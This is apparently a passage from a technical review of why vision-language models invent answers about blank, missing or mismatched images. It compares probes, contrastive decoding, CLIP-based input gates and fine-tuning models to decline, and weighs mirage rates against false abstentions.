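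These averages fit the proposal, but a low PHI doesn't imply a false picture, because the index follows only the correct answer. If the wording strongly suggests "no" and the correct answer is "yes", the PHI is negative even though the model's answer comes entirely from the text. The question format may also raise the PHI on multiple-choice benchmarks, because a list of options makes the letter "C" a much more likely reply than it would be to "What is the answer?"

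The correlations also fit the proposal poorly. If models answer from text when the text is informative, mirages should be more common where PHI is high. But on MMMU-Pro, which has the highest average, the correlation is negative (−0.23).

None of these measurements detects a picture inside the model, and the researchers ran no causal interventions. They describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis in their limitations section, but the conference version of *Mirage Probes* is subtitled "Selective Construction of False Images in Vision Language Model Inference". Ahmed and colleagues argue that their training-loss account covers both mechanisms, so it can't help decide between them.

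### Why the image encoder shows no signal

The researchers also probed the image encoder and the projector, and found no signal. For matched pairs, they could not have found one, because both replies concern the same image and these components process only the image, so their activations are identical. In most current models, the activations of the visual tokens inside the language model are also identical, because these tokens come before the question and a token's activation can depend only on itself and earlier tokens, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*.

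The null result therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the encoder. An encoder that missed a fracture would produce the same activations for both members of a pair. In the unmatched sets the images do vary, so the result there is weak evidence that the type of image doesn't predict the label.

Evidence from activations limits where a model could represent a false picture. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a blue banana. Replacing activations at the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, while replacing them at the image tokens produced nearly all of the effect. A real picture seems to act through tokens that the question can't alter. A false picture evoked by the question would have to be in the activations of the text tokens, where it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary expectation about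 the answer.

### Shortcuts in other detectors

In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that an internal signal can predict errors without depending on the image. They studied detectors of invented objects in captions and did not examine *Mirage Probes*. Models tend to invent objects late in a caption, so they tested a word's position as a detector. Averaged over six models, it scored 79.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 81.3 for the best internal detector.

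That detector adds up the attention from a word to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, it worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank gray image and kept the caption. When they asked the model to describe the least obvious objects first, the detector's performance fell to near chance. A detector based only on the image tokens lost its predictive power when the image was blank, as it should.

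*Mirage Probes* averages over many tokens, so the position of a single word can't explain its results, but the length of the reply might. A classifier that uses only length would be an easy way to check. Another easy check would be to run the probe on answers about black images. If it detects answers based on text alone, it should label almost every confident one as a mirage.

### Black and noisy images

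In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested black images and random noise, asking nine open models 1,000 questions each. A linear probe distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, yet the share of questions on which the models invented an answer varied widely.

| Model | Invented answers, black image | Invented answers, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% |
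| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 57.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% |

These figures compare black images with noise, which the larger studies of black images do not. Noise led to fewer invented answers than black images in six models and more in three, so a result for one input does not reliably predict the result for the other.

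The probe's accuracy may not show that the model represents the question as unanswerable, because a black image differs from a typical photograph in almost every patch and a probe could detect that difference alone. Hong and Quan conclude only that the missing content registers somewhere in the model, not that the model uses the signal.

They also measured whether a black image made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more likely. They counted the image as registered if the probability per token rose about 4.5-fold. However, a very unlikely sentence can become 4.5 times as likely and still be unlikely. In 28.1% of cases, the black image met this threshold and clearly changed the output probabilities, but the model still invented an answer.

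Earlier versions of the paper put that share at 75.9%. They counted a reply as invented if the model gave it a higher probability than a fixed refusal sentence. A model almost always gives its own wording a higher probability, even when its reply is a refusal, so the earlier versions miscounted 4,299 refusals as invented replies.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can change an internal signal to test whether it affects the model's reply. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) did this in *TRAPSBench*, using simulated physics videos. Some videos hide the outcome behind a wall or end before it happens, and each of these has an answerable counterpart. They also paired intact videos with unanswerable questions.

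In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on videos in which a wall hid the outcome also detected unanswerable questions about intact videos, with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is chance). It can't have been detecting the wall, because the test videos had none. The score was still 0.87 on cases where the model had answered confidently instead of abstaining. Both scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer.

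They then subtracted the average activation for answerable videos from the average for unanswerable ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations should encourage abstention, and subtracting it should discourage it. The table shows how often the models abstained before and after.

| Model | Answerable, ordinary prompt, signal added | Answerable, prompt permits "I don't know", signal added | Unanswerable, prompt permits "I don't know", signal subtracted |
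|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the signal changed the replies. For Qwen, adding the signal had almost no effect unless the prompt allowed the model to abstain, which may help explain why one sentence allowing abstention made such a difference in Wang and Nalisnick's tests. But the change to the signal may be larger than any that occurs naturally, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak signal causes mirages. It also didn't include black or missing images.

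Models may not have one internal signal for every kind of unanswerable question. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted a few internal features of LLaVA-1.6 that they had linked to answering or abstaining. This worked best when the image or the answer options didn't fit the question, and less well when the correct option was missing.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports an apparently conflicting result for valid images. When three models answered yes-or-no questions about objects incorrectly, the correct answer was the top prediction at some middle layer in 68% to 91% of the errors. Replacing activations almost never corrected the final answer, and Zhang concludes that the models don't use the encoded answer.

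Neither half of this result is convincing. The middle layers matched the correct answer in at least 95% of wrong "no" replies but fewer than 5% of wrong "yes" replies. A general leaning toward "yes" would produce the same pattern. The replacement activations came from questions that the model had answered correctly, but whose correct answer was the opposite of the original question's. Because these were yes-or-no questions, that opposite answer was the one the model had already wrongly given, so there was little reason to expect a correction.

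Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, made a more informative swap using pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. They copied the activation of the prompt's last token from the run on the edited picture into the run on the ordinary one. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the effect on the answer stayed small until layer 27 of 36, where it more than tripled. Most of the increase came from the attention step, in which the last token draws on information from earlier ones. Even the full effect was small, because the model usually gave the ordinary number of legs for the edited picture too.

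## Trials of detectors and of training to decline

Testing a remedy for mirages also tests explanations of what causes them. For example, if training on black images stops a model from answering when the image is black but not when it is the wrong image, the model can't have learned a general rule about missing evidence.

### Subtracting the language prior

The best-known early remedy, proposed by Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, runs the model twice for each word it generates, once with the real image and once with a heavily noised copy. With the noised copy, the model has to rely mostly on its language prior, so subtracting those predictions from the ones made with the real image should leave what the image contributed.

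A model gives each candidate word a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Visual contrastive decoding replaces that score:

new score = (1 + α) × logit with the real image − α × logit with the noised image

Leng and colleagues set α to 1, so each word's new score is twice its logit with the real image minus its logit with the noised copy. One of their pictures shows a black banana, and the more noise they added, the more the model favored "yellow" and "green" over "black". Suppose, for example, that the real picture gives "yellow" a logit of 2.0 and "black" 1.8, while the noised copy gives them 3.0 and 0.5. The new scores are 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 for "yellow" and 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 for "black", so the answer changes from "yellow" to "black", which is correct. Because subtraction can also promote absurd words, the method first discards any word whose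 probability with the real image is less than a tenth of the top word's.

This does little against mirages. If the original image is black, both runs rely on the model's prior. When their logits are equal, the formula returns the original score, since (1 + α)z − αz = z. If no image arrived, there is nothing to add noise to.

Later work also casts doubt on the method's value for valid images. Leng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, which tests whether models name absent objects. F1 combines precision and recall. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the method on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with the model always picking its most probable answer. Half of the correct answers in POPE are "yes".

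| POPE subset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, contrastive | "Yes" answers, ordinary | "Yes" answers, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | 87.1% | 88.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | 80.9% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

The method pushed the model towards "yes" on both subsets. This helped where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and hurt where it had answered "yes" too often. The noised pictures mostly made the model answer "no" instead of bringing out invented objects as intended, so subtracting its response to them favored "yes".

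Yin and colleagues trace most of the other gains to the rule that discards improbable words. Leng and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, in which a model sometimes picks its second choice. In one example, the model is asked about a cell phone that isn't there, and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling therefore gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. The rule discards any word less than a tenth as probable as the top choice. The cutoff here is 9.12%, so the rule removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, without any subtraction. The case against the method is strongest for yes-or-no questions like this one, where a general shift towards one answer can be mistaken for better vision.

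Researchers are still developing the idea. *Mask What Matters* (2026), for instance, hides the most salient parts of the picture instead of adding noise. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of contrastive methods, includes one that disturbs the instruction instead of the image. *ClearSight* (2025) points out two drawbacks of the original method, which are that the second run slows the model down and that subtracting the prior makes the text less coherent.

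### Checking the image before releasing an answer

Miah and colleagues built a detector that works without changing the model. It classifies each image as related to the question, unrelated or blank, and replaces the model's answer with a refusal if the image is unrelated or blank.

Blank frames are relatively easy to detect. The detector measures how much the brightness varies across the picture and how unevenly that variation is spread over its patches, and flags an image if either figure is very low. It caught all 4,751 black images and wrongly flagged only 120 of the 14,253 real ones, mostly low-contrast micrographs and documents. The second measure might also catch random pixels, since every patch of pure noise varies by about the same amount, but the test used only black frames and real images. For a missing image, Miah and colleagues propose substituting a black one for the detector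 to flag, though software could also detect the absence by counting the attached files.

Judging whether a real picture fits the question is harder. The detector uses CLIP, a pair of encoders whose developers trained them to give matching images and captions similar lists of numbers. CLIP is separate from the vision-language model, and the researchers leave it frozen, which means they don't train it further. The alignment score takes five steps:

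1. CLIP's text encoder converts the question into a list of numbers.
2. The image passes through the 32 layers of CLIP's image encoder. After each layer, the detector converts every patch into the same format as the question.
3. At each layer, the detector finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their cosine similarities.
4. From these 32 averages, it calculates the mean over the last 16 layers ("late"), the difference between that and the mean over the first 16 ("gain"), and the slope of a straight line through all 32.
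5. It combines these with the similarity between the question and the whole image after the last layer ("final"):

score = 0.50 × final + 0.25 × late + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

In a check on five subject areas, related and unrelated images both had a similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 in the early layers. In the late layers, similarity rose to about 0.20 for related images and stayed at 0.12 to 0.14 for unrelated ones.

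For example, a related image with a final similarity of 0.27, a late mean of 0.20 and an early mean of 0.12 would score 0.135 + 0.050 + 0.012 = 0.197, ignoring the slope, which is tiny if measured per layer. An unrelated image with values of 0.15, 0.13 and 0.12 would score 0.109. About two thirds of the difference comes from the final similarity. The researchers' tests also suggest that tracking the layers adds little. A trained classifier that used only the final similarity sorted 82.1% of inputs correctly, compared with 83.5% for a simple threshold on the full score.

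The complete detector is an ensemble that adds pixel statistics, a prediction of whether the image is medical, and the vision-language model's label for the image. A classifier trained on 4,000 labeled examples makes the final decision.

| | Alignment score alone | Ensemble, across 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inputs let through, share of all inputs | 7.5% | 5.9–7.2% |
| Invalid inputs let through, share of invalid inputs | 10.0% | 7.9–9.6% |
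| Valid images refused | about 34% | 19–36% |

Without a detector, even the best of these models gave mirages on 76% of invalid inputs, so the reduction is large. But the last row shows that the detectors also refused many valid images, which the ensemble's overall accuracy of 84.5–88.4% doesn't show. The 34% for the alignment score is calculated from its error rate of 16.5% of all inputs. Wrong images that it let through account for 7.5 points and wrong images that it labeled blank for about 0.4, which leaves 8.6 points for refused valid images. Valid images make up a quarter of the inputs, so it refused 8.6/25, or 34%, of them.

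On an older graphics card, the detector added only 174 milliseconds to the 2,675 that the vision-language model needed, or 6.5%. The alignment score can run first, which avoids calling the model on rejected inputs, but the ensemble can run only after the model has produced its label.

### Why in-domain wrong images get through

The detector caught every black image, so it missed only wrong images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model, the ensemble let through 752 of 3,751 in-domain wrong images (20%) and 147 of 3,751 out-of-domain ones (4%). On ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, it let through 266 of 400 in-domain wrong images. Neither the alignment score nor the model's own labels did better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another one.

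CLIP measures whether a picture fits the topic of the question, and a question about fluid around the lungs fits almost any chest X-ray. A hospital could catch misfiled scans by comparing the patient identifiers in the request and the image file.

Semantic entropy performed poorly as a detector. It measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times, on the theory that guesses vary more than knowledge. It scored 0.606 at separating valid from invalid inputs, where 0.5 is chance, and Ahmed and colleagues got 0.604 in their own test. Invented answers are apparently almost as consistent as answers about real pictures.

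Attention was no better as a guide, because a model can process an image and still answer from the question. In a small experiment with Gemma3-4B, Miah and colleagues found that unrelated images received about 70% as much attention per token as matching ones.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues changed the model itself with a method called TIDE, which has two stages. Stage 1 trains only the projector. It compares the model's representation of a question with its representations of five images, one of which is correct. If s₀ is the cosine similarity for the correct image and s₁ to s₄ are those for the others, the loss is:

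loss = −ln [exp(s₀/0.2) / Σ exp(sₖ/0.2)], summed over all five images

A model that scores all five images as equally similar to the question has a loss of ln 5 = 1.61, and the loss approaches zero as the correct image's score rises above the others. This stage doesn't involve answers, so it can teach a model to tell images apart but not what to write about a bad one.

Stage 2 trains the model on inputs that ordinary training data leaves out. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times, with the same kinds of image as in the researchers' test. The model learns to give the usual answer when the image is right and to give a fixed refusal when the image is black or wrong, such as "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." The training changes only an adapter, a small add-on to the language model, and took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

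The researchers did 15 training runs on ten models. Mirage rates on invalid inputs fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The lowest rate, 2.9%, came from a version of InternVL3-8B that also declined 44.3% of the valid images, which makes the result less impressive. The table compares four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differ only in their random seed.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirage rate on invalid inputs | On in-domain wrong images | False abstention | Accuracy with the right image |
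|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.0% | 37.5% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 35.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 15.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Seed 3 | 12.1% | 30.9% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

All four runs cut the mirage rate on black images to between zero and 1.1%. With seed 0, however, the model answered questions about wrong in-domain images almost as often as before. The runs that did better on those images also declined about a quarter of the valid ones.

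The improvement extended beyond the training subjects. When the researchers left one subject area out of training and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for models trained on every area. On the separate MMStar benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy.

Training also made the model much less sensitive to the prompt. An instruction to answer directly doubled the unmodified model's mirage rate, but raised the trained seed-0 version's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. This matters for software that needs answers in a strict format.

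### Which training examples matter

To find out which part of the training was responsible, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the adapter on different sets of examples, without Stage 1.

| Training examples | All invalid inputs | Black | In-domain wrong | Out-of-domain wrong | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
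| Valid and black | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and in-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and out-of-domain wrong | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Generic refusal training | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The short answers in the training data may explain much of the jump to 96.4% after training on valid images alone. Their median length is three tokens, so the model learned to reply in a word or two, which has a similar effect to telling it to answer directly. The fairest baseline for the other rows is therefore 96.4%, not 44.7%.

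Adding black images to the training data corrected the model's responses to black images but helped with almost nothing else. The model seems to have learned to decline when an image is black, rather than whenever an image lacks the answer. Training on in-domain wrong images carried over well to out-of-domain ones, but the model still answered questions about most black images. These results suggest that training to decline may not carry over to inputs it didn't include, such as random noise or a missing file.

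Generic refusal training taught the model to decline unanswerable questions paired with valid images. It still gave mirages on 77.3% of invalid inputs (77.3–80.7% across three seeds). The model needed training examples in which the image was the reason to refuse. The details of those examples mattered less. Wrong images picked at random worked as well as the carefully chosen mixture (5.8%), and so did a single refusal sentence for all three kinds of bad input (5.5%).

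The contribution of Stage 1 is doubtful. With seed 2, adding Stage 1 to Stage 2 barely changed the mirage rate (6.0%, against 6.1% for Stage 2 alone) but raised false abstention from 22.2% to 29.2%. The full method did somewhat better than the adapter alone on MMStar, at 5.2% against 7.3%. Stage 1 without Stage 2 raised the rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%, so a model that is better at telling images apart won't necessarily decline to answer when it gets the wrong one. The researchers didn't test Stage 2 alone on the other nine models, where Stage 1 may be more useful.

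### Blurred images

Ahmed and colleagues also blurred valid images to see whether the model trained with Stage 2 alone would decline more often. Its training had included no blurred images. σ is the strength of the blur, and "wrong" is approximate because it is what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| Blur | Unmodified: declined | Correct | Wrong | Trained: declined | Correct | Wrong |
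|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 45.4% | 44.8% | 22.2% | 50.6% | 27.2% |
| σ = 2 | 8.6% | 42.6% | 48.8% | 26.8% | 46.6% | 26.6% |
| σ = 4 | 13.0% | 36.4% | 50.6% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 20.0% |
| σ = 8 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 74.8% | 14.8% | 10.4% |

As the images became blurrier, the unmodified model kept answering, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The trained model declined to answer more often. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell only from 65% without blur to 59% at the strongest blur, so it must have declined mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

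For people who photograph documents or street signs, this is the most encouraging result in the trials. However, at the strongest blur the trained model gave 8.6 points fewer correct answers than the unmodified model, though some of the unmodified model's extra correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Like Wang and Nalisnick's tests of noisy photographs, the trial did not measure how well people could answer from the images the model declined.

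### Detectors, prompts and training compared

A method that declines more often will usually have a lower mirage rate, so a fair comparison holds the false abstention rate constant. Ahmed and colleagues found a simple way to adjust how often a trained model declines. Both of its refusal sentences begin with the same token, so raising that token's logit at the first decoding step makes the model more likely to decline, and lowering it makes the model less likely to.

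Before this adjustment, the mirage rates of the runs with seeds 0 and 2 differed by 8.1 points. At equal false abstention, they differed by at most 2.7 points. Most of the difference between these two runs therefore came from how readily the model declined rather than how well it recognized a bad image.

The next table compares trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the unmodified model behind a gate, a detector that withholds the model's answer when the image is too dissimilar to the question. The gate measures similarity with SigLIP, an encoder pair like CLIP. Each cell gives the mirage rate on invalid inputs, then the accuracy with the right image.

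| Limit on false abstention | SigLIP gate | Both stages, seed 2 | Stage 2 only, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.8% / 52.2% | 12.1% / 55.4% | 11.9% / 57.6% |
| 10% | 10.0% / 48.0% | 10.3% / 54.0% | 9.3% / 56.2% |
| 20% | 7.0% / 42.2% | 7.7% / 50.0% | 6.7% / 52.6% |
| 30% | 5.2% / 36.0% | 5.8% / 45.2% | 4.3% / 48.2% |

The mirage rates are close, but the trained versions are more accurate. Part of that advantage comes from practice with this kind of question, since training on valid images alone also raised accuracy, from 49.0% to 56.2% under a stricter grader. Adding the gate to the model trained only on valid images would show how much of the advantage comes from better decisions about when to decline.

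Prompting did worse than either. The gate and the abstention instruction both had a mirage rate of 7.0%, but the gate's false abstention rate was 20%, compared with 38% for the instruction.

The gate's good results depend on the model behind it. Unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B declines many bad inputs by itself, including some that the gate misses. InternVL3.5-8B declines them less often, and at a false abstention rate of 2.6%, its mirage rate was 32.5% with the gate and 16.5% after training. The researchers could match false abstention between the two methods in 13 runs. Training had the clearly lower mirage rate in nine of these and the gate in one.

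A gate can also use the model's activations. Ahmed and colleagues adapted the difference probe from *Mirage Probes* to detect invalid inputs. Under the response-only judge, the probe had a mirage rate of 13.1% and a false abstention rate of 26.8%, compared with 6.4% and 22.2% for the Stage 2 adapter. The activations contain usable information about bad images, but training the model to act on that information worked better than using a separate probe to read it.

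### Comparing answers with and without the image

A system can also make the comparison from *Mirage Probes* while it is running, by asking the question again without the image and treating an unchanged answer as suspect. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study by O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) that applied this to MARCUS, a system for diagnosing heart disease. In MARCUS, a coordinating program consults several specialized vision-language models and compares each model's answer with its answers to rephrased questions and to the question without the image.

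The individual models had mirage rates similar to leading general models. Asadi and colleagues report that the checks reduced the combined system's mirage rate to zero and preserved its diagnostic accuracy. They don't say how many cases they tested or how often the system wrongly declined to answer, so it's hard to compare this result with the other remedies.

False alarms are a likely weakness, because a correct reading of a healthy patient's scan can match the answer the model gives without the scan. The labels in *Mirage Probes* may be wrong for the same reason. Rephrasing the question doesn't solve this, because the correct answer for a healthy heart stays the same. Checking against a second type of scan, as MARCUS does, could help, but many products receive only one image. Every check also requires at least one extra call to the model, which uses far more compute than a CLIP-based gate.

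### Choosing how often to decline

As with the abstention instruction, the best setting depends on the share of invalid inputs and how harmful a mirage is compared with a false abstention. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, 2% of them invalid and split equally among black, in-domain wrong and out-of-domain wrong images, and one mirage does as much harm as 20 false abstentions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with both stages and seed 2. Total harm is 20 times the number of mirages plus the number of false abstentions.

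| Setting | Mirages among 200 invalid images | False abstentions among 9,800 valid images | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 89 | 157 | 1,945 |
| Trained, 5% false abstention | 24 | 490 | 974 |
| Trained, 10% false abstention | 21 | 980 | 1,392 |
| Trained, 20% false abstention | 15 | 1,960 | 2,268 |
| Trained, no adjustment (29.2%) | 12 | 2,862 | 3,102 |

The 5% setting is the best of these, with half the total harm of the unmodified model. The trained model without adjustment is the worst, although it has the lowest mirage rate. Going from 5% to 10% would prevent 3.6 mirages but add 490 refusals, or about 136 for each mirage prevented. If 20% of the images were invalid, the same step would add only 11 refusals for each mirage prevented, and the best setting in the table would be 20%.

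These totals probably overstate the harm from refusals, since many refusals replace wrong answers. At the 5% setting, the trained model was as accurate on valid images as the unmodified one.

The mix of invalid inputs matters as much as their number. A hospital's software could catch missing and black images with a file count and a brightness check, so the remaining invalid images would mostly be misfiled scans. At 10% false abstention, the trained model gives a mirage on 27.0% of in-domain wrong images, compared with 37.2% for the unmodified model. If all 200 invalid images were of this kind, training would prevent about 20 mirages and add about 820 refusals, or about 40 for each mirage prevented. If one mirage is considered as bad as 20 refusals, the hospital would do better to keep the unmodified model and check patient identifiers.
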